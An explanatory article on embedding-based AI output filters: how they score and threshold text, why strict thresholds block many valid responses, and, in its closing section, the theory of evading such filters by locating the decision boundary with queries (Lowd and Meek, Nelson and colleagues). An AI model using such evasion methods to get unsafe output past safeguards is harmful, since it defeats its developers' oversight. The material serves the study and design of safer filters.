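# Embedding-based safety filters: why they block valid outputs, miss unsafe ones, and can be attacked at the decision boundary

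## How an embedding-based output filter decides what to block

A safety filter is a program that blocks text passing between an AI model and its users when that text breaks a stated policy. Some filters check the user's prompt, while an output filter checks the model's response. Developers add filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests still sometimes answer them. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But* (Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) found that Mistral 7B, a small open language model, could label unsafe prompts fairly well when asked, but still gave unsafe answers to such prompts.

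Many filters work on a text's embedding rather than directly on its words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. A safety classifier turns the embedding into a score for how likely the text is to be unsafe under the policy, and the filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold. The older approach was to count words. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that classifiers built on word counts were brittle on text unlike their training data. Embeddings should help with such text, because two texts can have similar meanings but share few words.

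Harmless and harmful texts can have nearly the same embedding. When they do, a filter will block some valid outputs and let some unsafe ones through, and a person who wants unsafe outputs can search for the ones it misses.

### One response, from text to verdict

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot what a paracetamol overdose does to the liver, and the chatbot gives a correct clinical answer. The filter checks the answer before the student receives it.

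An encoder (a model that turns text into embeddings) splits the response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each. The filter needs one list for the whole text, and a common way to get it is to take the average. *InGuard* (2026), a filter for the prompts that people give to image generators, uses

$$\bar{e} = \frac{\sum_i m_i e_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. Real embeddings are long. The encoder in *Reflex-Guard* (2026), another prompt filter, produces 384 numbers per text. Two are enough to show the arithmetic, so let the student's answer have the embedding $z = (0.8, 0.3)$. Imagine that the first number rises with talk of drugs and poisoning and the second with the style of an instruction manual. (The numbers in a real embedding rarely have a meaning that anyone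 can name.)

The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant: $s = w \cdot z + b$. With $w = (1.5, 2.0)$ and $b = -1.0$,

$$s = 1.5 \times 0.8 + 2.0 \times 0.3 - 1.0 = 0.8.$$

The developer has set the threshold at 0.5. Since 0.8 is above it, the student gets a refusal.

The developer collects texts labeled safe or unsafe, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the unsafe texts tend to score higher. The developer sets the threshold separately and can change it later without retraining.

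The same filter passes a soup recipe at (0.1, 0.5), which scores 0.15, and blocks instructions for an overdose at (0.9, 0.5), which score 1.35. It passes another unsafe text at (0.7, 0.2), which scores 0.45. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score equals the threshold, here the straight line $1.5z_1 + 2z_2 = 1.5$. A text's distance from this line is the difference between its score and the threshold, divided by the length of $w$, which is 2.5. The harmless clinical account is 0.12 from the line on the blocked side, and the unsafe text that passed is 0.02 from it on the other side. No threshold classifies both texts correctly, because the harmless one has the higher score.

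A small neural network often replaces the weighted sum, which lets the boundary curve, and many filters convert the score to a probability. The filter still compares the result with a threshold. For example, the output filter in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) takes in the prompt and response together, computes a probability of harm, and replaces the response with a canned refusal if the probability is high enough. The threshold is 0.5 in "mild" mode and 0.8 in "strict" mode. Because a higher threshold blocks less, the "strict" mode is actually the more permissive one, so it's better to check the threshold than to rely on the setting's name.

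### Three designs

A filter can get its embedding from a separate text encoder, from the AI model whose output it checks, or from a second language model fine-tuned as a classifier. These designs differ in how much computation they need and what information the score is based on.

A separate encoder embeds only the text that the developer gives it. If that text is just the response, the filter can't take the prompt into account. "Yes, you can mix the two" is harmless in reply to a question about paints and possibly dangerous in reply to one about cleaning products, but it gets the same embedding, and so the same score, in both cases. The developer can also pass in the prompt, as the auto-tuning filter does. The attraction of a separate encoder is speed, since the encoder is small and the classifier on top of it is even smaller.

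A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the AI model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. In a model that writes from left to right, the activations at each token depend on all the text before it, so the input to a probe on the response already includes information about the prompt. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a small network on Mistral's last-layer activations at the final token of the prompt, and the activations at this one position were enough to detect most unsafe prompts. Linear probes did nearly as well from about the fifteenth layer on, roughly halfway through the model.

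That probe judged only prompts, but OutGuard, the method in *Safe responses matter* (2026), applies the idea to outputs. It trains one probe per layer, keeps those that do well on held-out data, and releases a text if more than half of them classify it as safe. Language models label the generated texts used for training, so the probes learn to reproduce those models' judgements, including their mistakes. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which an outside company that rents the model normally lacks.

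*Reflex-Guard* describes language models that act as judges or classifiers as the dominant approach. A well-known example is Llama Guard, released in 2023 by Inan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to classify both prompts and responses. Such a classifier can process a whole conversation, but it requires running a second large model on every message, which is hard to do within a tenth of a second.

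This last design also has an embedding and a boundary, even though the classifier just writes "safe" or "unsafe". The final layer of a language model computes an embedding of the text so far and scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of that embedding with a vector for the word. The score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" is therefore again a weighted sum $w \cdot z$, where $z$ is the embedding and $w$ is the difference between the two word vectors. Fine-tuning changes the embedding to suit this task.

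Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the designs on prompts. Llama Guard flagged 56% of the unsafe prompts in WildJailbreak, a dataset in which many requests are disguised, while their probe flagged 87%. Both correctly passed 99% of a set of ordinary exam questions. This is weaker evidence for probes than it looks, because the researchers had trained their probe on other examples from WildJailbreak and had not retrained Llama Guard. The exam questions were also easy to classify, since few of them resemble a dangerous request.

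### Counting the errors

The filter can make two kinds of error. It can allow an unsafe output, which is a false negative, or block a valid one, which is a false positive. The probe missed 13% of unsafe prompts and flagged 1% of benign ones. If a filter had the same error rates on 10,000 responses, of which 100 were unsafe, it would allow 13 unsafe responses and block 99 valid ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
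|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 87 | 13 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Valid | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 186 | 9,814 | 10,000 |

The filter's operating point is its pair of error rates, 13% and 1%. The base rate is the share of responses that are unsafe, 1% here, and it strongly affects what fraction of blocked responses are valid. Over half of the blocked responses in the table are valid, even though the filter blocks only 1% of valid responses. If the base rate were 0.1%, the filter would block about 9 unsafe responses and about 100 valid ones.

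A larger classifier in the same experiment, which took the activations at every token as input, caught 95% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 15% of the exam questions. Lowering a single classifier's threshold likewise produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

Researchers often report AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe output scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the toy example, the unsafe texts score 1.35 and 0.45 and the safe ones 0.8 and 0.15. The unsafe text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it also ignores the base rate, and two filters with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many safe outputs they block and how many unsafe ones they miss.

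### Why neighbours can differ in safety

The numbers in the toy example were chosen to place the clinical account and the instructions for an overdose close together, but real encoders are likely to place them close together too. A typical text encoder learns from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two versions of one sentence. Its developers adjust it until the embeddings of each pair lie close together and the embeddings of unrelated texts lie far apart. Whether two texts count as belonging together depends largely on their wording and topic, not on whether they are harmful.

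A clinical account of an overdose and instructions for causing one mention the same drug, organ and symptoms. They differ in purpose and in a few sentences, which may make up only a small part of the text. Encoders are trained to place texts with similar content close together, so an encoder may put these two side by side. The same training separates a threatening letter from a fraudulent invoice, because they have little in common except that most policies treat both as unsafe. The texts a filter has to block therefore tend to fall in many separate regions, each surrounded by valid texts.

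Developers can reshape the embedding space through further training. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters for image generators, describes LatentGuard, which maps text embeddings into a second space trained specifically for safety. It then measures how similar each prompt is to a stored list of harmful concepts and flags any prompt that scores above 9.0131. Thresholds aren't comparable across filters, and another filter in the same audit uses 0.5. This kind of training should help with texts like those in the training set. It can't help when the difference between safe and unsafe isn't in the text, for example when it depends on who is asking. Experiments are needed to measure how much safe and unsafe texts still overlap after such training.

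### Errors that somebody chooses

In the table, 13 of 10,000 responses were unsafe and got past the filter. An ordinary user runs into one by accident, when the model writes something unsafe and the filter misses it.

The filter is a fixed function, so the same text always gets the same embedding, score and verdict. An attacker who finds one unsafe text that passes can get it through every time, whatever the filter's average false-negative rate, and can share it with others. Researchers call the search for such texts evasion. The attacker changes an unsafe output so that the filter allows it but it is still useful to the attacker.

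A low average error rate makes an attacker's search longer but does not rule out success. For a filter that misses one unsafe text in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent tries is $1 - 0.999^n$, or about 63% after a thousand tries and 95% after three thousand. Real tries are not independent, because variants of one text are close together in the embedding space and tend to pass or fail together. This can make blind guessing slower than the formula suggests, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than blind guessing.

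The average also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of the unsafe texts in a test set. One misses 1% of the texts on every topic. The other misses every text on a single topic, which makes up 1% of those texts, and catches everything else. The second filter gives no protection against an attacker who cares about that topic. The average over a random sample of traffic is the right measure of how often ordinary use goes wrong, but security depends on the worst gap that somebody can find and reach.

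An attacker's prompt that once produced text that passed the filter may not do so again, because chatbots choose their words with some randomness. The developer can also watch for repeated use, suspend accounts and retrain the classifier. These measures shorten the time a gap in the filter can be exploited, but only after someone on the developer's side has noticed it.

### An early design: the Stable Diffusion checker

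The filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, illustrates most of this and is simple enough to read line by line. Stability AI released the generator in August 2022, and its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, described a safety classifier that was on by default and had parameters anyone could adjust. The *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, from CompVis, the research group behind the model, warned that the training data contained adult material and called for additional safety mechanisms before any use in a product.

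The checker works on images. It relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for pictures and one for text. According to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, their training maximises the similarity between images and the texts that go with them. A picture can therefore be compared with a concept. In the code, Hugging Face's *safety checker*, there are seventeen stored embeddings of unsafe concepts, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each with its own threshold $t_k$. For an image with embedding $z$ the program computes

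$$s_k = \cos(z, c_k) - t_k + a$$

and returns a black image if any of the seventeen results is above zero. The cosine is the product $z \cdot c_k$ after scaling both lists to length 1, so each test is a weighted sum plus a constant, just as in the toy example, and the checker is seventeen such classifiers joined by "or".

The term $a$ is an adjustment that normally equals zero. Three further embeddings represent concepts that call for special care. A match with one of them raises $a$ to 0.01 but doesn't block the image by itself, as shown in Bumblebee's version of the *safety checker*. If the threshold were 0.200, an image with a cosine of 0.195 would normally score −0.005 and pass, but after a special-care match it would score 0.005 and fail. According to a comment next to $a$ in the Hugging Face code, raising it makes the filter stronger "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering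 benign images".

Users soon encountered false positives. When Boykis (2022) asked for a picture of dolphins, the checker blocked it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) did not use the checker for measurements because of its high false-positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users. The checker's model card gives no error rates, and its sections on testing and results are empty.

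Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* says the developers hid the filter's list of concepts to make reverse-engineering less likely. When natolambert, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, proposed adding an explanation of the checker to the model's public page, another user asked for at least broad hints about the concepts, so that people could tell whether the filter was blocking too much. Hiding the list offered little protection, since everyone who downloaded the model also downloaded the seventeen embeddings and their thresholds. *DiffGuard* (2024) reports that researchers have since identified the concepts.

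## Why overlap makes a strict filter block many valid responses

When a developer lowers a filter's threshold, the filter blocks more valid responses. The size of the increase depends on how much the scores of valid and unsafe responses overlap. Estimated with a simple statistical model, the increase is large even for classifiers that would count as very good in most other fields.

### The trade-off in numbers

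Suppose the scores of valid responses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of unsafe responses follow the same curve moved up by a distance $d$:

$$\text{valid: } s \sim N(0,1), \qquad \text{unsafe: } s \sim N(d,1).$$

Let $t$ be the threshold and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$. Then

$$\text{false negatives} = \Phi(t-d), \qquad \text{false positives} = 1-\Phi(t).$$

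The AUC follows from the same two curves. Take a random unsafe score and subtract a random valid one. The difference has mean $d$ and variance $1+1=2$, and the AUC is the probability that it is positive:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives these formulas for normal curves of any width. The equal-width version is a standard tool. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses it to simulate scores with a chosen AUC, and *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) uses it to calculate error probabilities.

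For a classifier with an AUC of 0.90, the distance $d$ is $1.28 \times \sqrt{2} = 1.81$, since $\Phi(1.28) = 0.90$. To miss only 5% of unsafe responses, the developer has to set the threshold 1.64 standard deviations below the unsafe mean, at 0.17. The mean for valid responses is 0, so 43% of them score above 0.17. The same calculation gives the rest of this table.

| AUC | $d$ | Valid responses blocked at 5% false negatives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
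|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

In *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, Gneiting and Vogel (2018) propose calling an AUC between 0.85 and 0.95 "strong" and one above 0.99 "nearly perfect". Under this model, a filter in the "strong" range that misses 1% of unsafe responses blocks at least half of the valid ones.

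Catching the last few unsafe responses means blocking many more valid ones. At an AUC of 0.99, lowering the false negative rate from 5% to 1% blocks another 12% of valid responses, and lowering it from 1% to 0.1% blocks another 25%. As the threshold falls, it moves into the tail of the unsafe curve, where few responses are left to catch, and towards the peak of the valid curve.

These figures assume that the developer has set the threshold correctly for the current traffic. The mammography paper also simulates a second set of scores by adding the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the AUC. But a filter's threshold stays fixed when the scores shift. Suppose a filter has an AUC of 0.99 and both error rates are 5%. If every score rises by 0.5, perhaps because a new version of the chatbot writes in a different style, false positives rise to 13% and false negatives fall to 1.6%.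 A developer who monitored only the AUC would miss this change.

### Why no other rule does better

A threshold is a crude rule, and it's natural to wonder whether a cleverer one would escape the trade-off. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson settled this in 1933. For every possible score $s$, define the likelihood ratio

$$L(s) = \frac{f_{\text{unsafe}}(s)}{f_{\text{valid}}(s)},$$

where the two $f$s are the heights of the unsafe and valid curves at $s$. Consider all rules that block at most some fixed share of valid responses. None of them misses fewer unsafe responses than the rule that blocks wherever $L$ is above a cutoff.

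The proof divides the range of scores into many small pieces. Blocking a piece catches some share of the unsafe responses and loses some share of the valid ones, and $L$ is the first share divided by the second. A developer who is willing to lose, say, 5% of valid responses should block the pieces with the highest $L$ first and stop when the loss reaches 5%. Any other selection that loses the same share of valid responses replaces some of those pieces with pieces that have a lower $L$, so it catches fewer unsafe responses.

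In the model with two equal curves, $L(s) = e^{ds - d^2/2}$, which rises with the score. Blocking the pieces with the highest $L$ therefore means blocking the highest scores, so a plain threshold is the best rule. The table gives the smallest share of valid responses that any rule using only the score can block while catching a given share of unsafe ones. A developer with the full embedding may do better if useful information was lost when the classifier reduced the embedding to one number. The same theorem applies to the embedding, with $L$ defined for each point in the embedding space.

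The ratio at the threshold also determines how many more valid responses the filter must block to catch more unsafe ones. With an AUC of 0.99 and 5% false negatives, the ratio is about 1, so catching another 0.1% of unsafe responses means blocking about another 0.1% of valid ones. At 1% false negatives, the ratio is 0.11, and catching another 0.1% of unsafe responses means blocking about another 0.9% of valid ones.

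### When unsafe outputs are rare

Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses, of which 0.1% are unsafe, and a filter with an AUC of 0.99 misses 5% of the unsafe ones. The filter catches 950 unsafe responses and misses 50. It also blocks 5% of the 999,000 valid responses, which is 49,950, so only about 2% of the responses it blocks are unsafe.

The share of blocks that are right is the filter's precision. With a base rate $\pi$, it equals

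$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FN})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FN}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FP}},$$

where FN and FP are the two error rates. With both at 5%, precision is 62% at a base rate of 8%, 16% at a base rate of 1%, and 2% at 0.1%.

The realistic base rate of unsafe outputs is unclear. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, uses 8%, based on earlier estimates of how many user queries are malicious. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that queries are only a proxy for what models do. If a chatbot refuses most malicious queries, the share of unsafe outputs should be well below 8%. Even at 8%, no model in the test had both a low miss rate and high precision.

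Many published figures come from test sets with a much higher share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic, and the papers don't draw attention to this. All seven classifiers in *Reflex-Guard* had a precision above 90%, but more than half of the test prompts were harmful. Precision measured on such a test set doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic.

Intrusion detectors in computer security have the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches all 20 can flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor for such detectors, and expected a security officer who kept getting them to start ignoring all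 alarms.

False alarms from an automatic filter affect users rather than tiring a human reviewer. In the example with a million responses, the filter blocks about 53 valid responses for each unsafe one it stops. For half of the blocked responses to be unsafe, the filter would have to block only about 0.1% of valid responses. In the two-curve model, doing this while still catching 95% of unsafe responses requires an AUC of about 0.9996.

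A threshold can be right even if its precision is low. Sameni's approach is to keep a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives small, with each error weighted by the harm it does. In the example, catching one more unsafe response means blocking about 1,000 more valid ones, so the threshold is right if a miss does about 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. At 1% false negatives, catching one more means blocking about 9,400 valid responses. A developer could reasonably accept that to stop instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it would be absurd to accept it to stop swearing.

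Human review also limits how many responses a filter can flag. Sameni considers a hospital that can examine only a limited number of the patients a classifier refers to it, and a team that checks flagged responses has the same constraint. If the team can read 5,000 of the million responses, the developer has to raise the threshold until the filter flags only that many. The filter then misses about 255 of the 1,000 unsafe responses, and about 15% of the responses the team reads are unsafe.

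### What a better encoder can fix

Some of the overlap comes from the texts themselves and some from the encoder, and a better encoder removes only the second part.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the chatbot's answer about paracetamol and the liver, of whom 990 are studying and 10 intend to hurt somebody. The policy counts a response as unsafe when it helps a person who means harm. A filter that uses only the text can either block the answer for everyone, with 990 false positives, or allow it for everyone, with 10 false negatives. No classifier that uses only the text can remove this overlap, however good its encoder.

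A filter might do better if it used other information, such as whether the request came from a hospital's account or what the person asked earlier. The developer could also rewrite the policy so that it prohibits the content regardless of who reads it, in some cases as a deliberate safety margin. The 990 refusals would then no longer count as errors, but the students still wouldn't get their answer.

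"Take two, not ten" and "take ten, not two" contain the same words, but one of them could be dangerous advice. An encoder that averaged a fixed list of numbers for each word would give both the same embedding. Modern encoders compute each token's numbers in context, so the averages differ, though perhaps not by much. Length limits also lose information, in a cruder way. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested four encoders, one of which read at most 256 tokens, on chatbot responses. That encoder gives two responses the same embedding if their first 256 tokens match, even if one contains something dangerous after that point. This kind of overlap can be reduced, because the difference between the responses is present in the text.

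The data-processing inequality makes the limit precise. Let $Y$ be whether a response is unsafe, $X$ its text and $Z$ its embedding. Since the encoder computes $Z$ from $X$ alone,

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The same limit holds for error rates, for a simple reason. Any rule that works on embeddings is also a rule that works on texts: compute the embedding, then apply the rule. So at any given rate of false positives, the best possible rule for texts misses no more than the best possible rule for embeddings. An encoder can preserve the information a text holds about safety or lose some of it, but it can't add any.

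Encoders are still useful, because a small classifier with a few thousand training examples cannot learn the best possible rule for raw text. A good encoder puts the information into a form that such a classifier can use.

Kadadekar's experiment gives some idea of how much overlap can be reduced. He trained the same kind of linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings of the same responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of chatbot answers with human labels, the AUC rose from 0.73 with the smallest encoder to 0.84 with the largest, so a better filter was possible than the one built on the smallest encoder. The gain doesn't prove that the smallest encoder lost the information that separates safe from unsafe responses, because it may have kept some of it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The largest encoder also gave the classifier 2,048 numbers per response instead of 384.

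It's harder to show that overlap is irreducible. If a larger encoder doesn't help, the texts may be ambiguous, or both encoders may be losing the same distinction. The clearest case of irreducible overlap is when identical texts need different verdicts.

### When the labels disagree

Researchers measure overlap using labels, and the people who label responses make mistakes and disagree about what the policy covers. These mistakes and disagreements can look like overlap even when the filter is working correctly.

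The effect can be large when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and the labelers get 1% of each group wrong. They label 99 of the unsafe responses and 99 of the 9,900 valid ones as unsafe. A perfect filter would allow those 99 valid responses, but the test would count each as a miss, giving a measured false-negative rate of 50%. In a test set with 5,000 responses of each kind, the same labeling error rate would give a perfect filter a measured false-negative rate of 1%. Either way, a developer can't use such labels to confirm a false-negative rate of 0.1%.

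Public datasets have this problem in some form. Kadadekar discarded every prompt and response that appeared more than once with opposite labels. No text classifier could have labeled both copies correctly. He checked only for exact duplicates, so pairs that differ by a word or two could still have opposite labels.

Having more people label each response and using the majority label reduces the effect of careless mistakes. It helps less when the policy is vague, because the labelers are not all answering the same question. One way to find out why labelers disagree is to tell them who requested the response and why. If they then agree, they had disagreed because the same text can serve different purposes. If they still disagree, the developer probably needs to write a clearer policy.

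### Where the two-curve model fails

The figures in the first table depend on the shape of the curves, and an AUC on its own allows a wide range of outcomes. A bound derived by Sameni can be rearranged to give

$$\text{FN} \times \text{FP} \le 1 - \text{AUC}.$$

Every blocked valid response scores higher than every missed unsafe one, so the classifier has ranked each such pair wrongly. Wrongly ranked pairs make up $1 - \text{AUC}$ of all pairs of one valid and one unsafe response, so the false positive rate times the false negative rate can be at most $1 - \text{AUC}$. With an AUC of 0.99 and a false negative rate of 5%, the false positive rate can be as high as 20%. If the false negative rate is 1%, the bound allows a false positive rate of up to 100%.

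Converting scores to probabilities changes the shape of both curves but keeps the responses in the same order, so the same operating points remain available. The model assumes only that some such rescaling makes both curves normal and equally wide. This assumption can fail in several ways. All four cases in the next table have an AUC of 0.99, and the scores of valid responses follow $N(0,1)$ in each.

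| Unsafe scores | Valid responses blocked at 5% false negatives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread as valid scores | 5% | 17% | 42% |
| 1.5 times the spread | 4% | 24% | 67% |
| Two clusters: 95% perfectly separated, 5% hard to separate | 0% | 36% | 81% |
| Heavy tail: 98% perfectly separated, 2% scored like valid responses | 0% | 50% | 95% |

In the case with two clusters, the hard 5% of unsafe responses outrank a random valid response only 80% of the time, while the other 95% always do, which gives an AUC of $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.99$. A developer who accepts 5% false negatives blocks no valid responses, because the filter can miss the whole hard cluster. To get down to 1%, the filter must catch most of that cluster, which blocks twice as many valid responses as in the equal-spread model. Such clusters do occur. *Reflex-Guard* reports that scores for different kinds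 of unsafe prompt were grouped around quite different averages.

The heavy tail could come from texts the encoder handles badly, such as those in a language that was rare in its training data. The filter scores 2% of unsafe responses like valid ones, so it has to block half of that 2% to reach a 1% false negative rate. A threshold strict enough to do that also blocks half of the valid responses.

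If the unsafe scores are instead less spread out than the valid ones, the first table overstates how many valid responses a strict threshold blocks. With two thirds of the spread, a filter with an AUC of 0.99 that misses 1% of unsafe responses blocks 11% of valid ones, down from 17%.

Gneiting and Vogel show that a threshold on the score is the best rule only if the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. For two normal curves, this requires equal spreads. If the unsafe curve is wider, responses with extremely low scores are also more likely to be unsafe than valid, so the best rule blocks responses at both extremes of the score.

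Gneiting and Vogel tested the equal-spread model on four real datasets, three medical and one of rain forecasts. The model clearly failed on the two datasets with thousands of cases and passed on the two with just over a hundred. The passes are only weak support for the model, because a test with so few cases can detect only large departures from it.

None of those datasets contains text, but Kadadekar's results allow a rough check on chatbot responses. One of his classifiers scores a response by its embedding's position along the line between the average unsafe embedding and the average safe one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with the largest encoder, it had an AUC of 0.74 and let through 26% of valid responses while missing 4.6% of unsafe ones. The two-curve model predicts that 22% of valid responses would get through. With the smallest encoder, the AUC was 0.67 and the classifier let through 17%, compared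 with a predicted 16%. The predictions are close in both cases, but the different shapes matter least for weak classifiers like these at about 5% false negatives.

Checking the 0.1% column would take far more data. Even if a filter catches all 1,000 unsafe responses in a test, its actual false-negative rate could be as high as 0.3%, because a filter with that rate would catch all 1,000 about one time in twenty.

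## What theory says about searching for a classifier's weak points

Error rates are averages over many responses, but an attacker usually starts with one unsafe text and wants a version of it that the filter allows. The difficulty depends on the text's distance from the decision boundary and the number of tries needed to find a version on the other side. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both, mostly with spam filters and image classifiers in mind. These theorems are about points in space and apply only partly to texts.

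### The distance to the boundary

In the toy filter, with weights $w = (1.5, 2.0)$, a text's distance from the boundary was the difference between its score and the threshold, divided by 2.5, the length of $w$. If the threshold is subtracted from the constant, so that $b = -1.5$ and the filter blocks a text when $w \cdot z + b$ is above zero, this distance is

$$\frac{|w \cdot z + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

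No shorter step changes the verdict. A step of length $r$ changes the score by at most $r \lVert w \rVert$, and only a step straight along $w$ changes it by that much, so a step in any other direction must be longer to reach the boundary. The overdose instructions at (0.9, 0.5) are $0.85 / 2.5 = 0.34$ from the boundary. Reaching it by lowering only the first number would take a step of 0.57.

Now suppose another unsafe answer is worded almost like the clinical account at (0.8, 0.3), and its embedding is (0.8, 0.35). It is only 0.16 from the boundary, less than half as far as the blatant instructions. This is typical of unsafe texts in the overlap. A developer who wants to allow most valid responses has to put the boundary close to them, so unsafe texts that resemble valid ones are also close to the boundary.

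Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the boundary 0.16 further from every text that was already blocked, which doubles the distance for the unsafe answer in clinical language. But the filter then also blocks the soup recipe, which scores 0.15.

### From average errors to the nearest error

A filter can do well on random variations of a text and still have an error very close to it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a formula that connects the two. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the $n$ numbers in an embedding, make many such noisy copies, and let $\mu$ be the share of copies that get the wrong verdict. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points across it matters. That part is a single normal number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however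 large $n$ is. So if the boundary is at distance $d$, then $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, and therefore

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$ and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.0 for an embedding of 896 numbers. Random noise of this length causes an error only 1% of the time because its length is spread over 896 directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. A change in that direction always causes an error, even though it is 13 times shorter.

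The distance also grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At one error in a million noisy copies, $d$ is 0.48, about twice what it was at one in a hundred. A developer who tests a filter with random variations and finds almost no errors has therefore learned little about how far away the nearest one is. (The rate $\mu$ is for copies of one text. It isn't the filter's false-negative rate over all unsafe responses.)

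Real boundaries curve, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error regions of any shape. It implies that at least half of the noisy copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, and that a flat boundary is the best case for the developer. This bound applies to the noisy copies, and the original point could be further from an error than they are.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers, using two standard collections of labeled pictures. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error they could find. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary, but the prediction could be well off for individual pictures. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest point the classifier would label a miniature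 poodle was at 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024. For a classifier trained to resist small deliberate changes, the errors were further away than predicted.

### How many answers locate a boundary

An attacker who doesn't know $w$ and $b$ can still submit inputs and see which ones the filter blocks. Each submission is a query, and query complexity is the number of queries needed to reach some goal.

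Finding the boundary along a single line takes few queries. In the toy example, the filter allows the soup recipe at (0.1, 0.5) and blocks the instructions at (0.9, 0.5), so the boundary crosses the line between them. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the crossing, and each further query halves the remaining interval. Ten queries narrow it from 0.8 to less than 0.001. Someone who could only observe the filter's decisions at random points along the line would need on the order of a thousand points to get as close.

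Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the first guarantees for this kind of search. Their attacker has one blocked example and one allowed example, can query any point, and knows which features the filter uses. The attacker also has an ideal message and a cost for each unit of change to each feature, and wants an allowed message whose total cost is close to the lowest possible. For linear filters with continuous features, they proved that the number of queries needed to get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost grows only polynomially with the number of features. The proof uses the fact that the lowest-cost way across a flat boundary is to change a single feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. If both numbers in the toy example cost the same to change, the lowest-cost way to get the overdose instructions across the boundary is to lower the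 second number by 0.425, whereas the shortest straight step changes both numbers by a total of 0.476.

Filters that check which words are present are harder to analyze, because a word is either present or absent, with nothing in between. Suppose the words in a message have weights 3, 5 and 9, and the filter blocks any total above 10. A fourth word with weight 0.5 can change the verdict only if some of the others add up to exactly 10, and none do. Three words have only eight combinations to check, but 300 words have about $10^{90}$. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a word ever matters is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker doesn't need to know which words matter. If every word change counts equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an allowed message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

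They also simulated the search on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 emails and set to block 10% of legitimate mail. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and how many words the attacker could use. The longest search took about 6.5 million queries. More than half of the messages found were within 17% of the lowest possible cost. These figures exclude the searches that never got started, which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

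*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to some curved boundaries. Its theorems require either the blocked set or the allowed set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The theorems therefore cover linear filters, for which both sets are convex, and anomaly detectors that allow everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour. They also assume that the filter is fixed and that the attacker can again query any point and starts with one blocked example and one allowed example.

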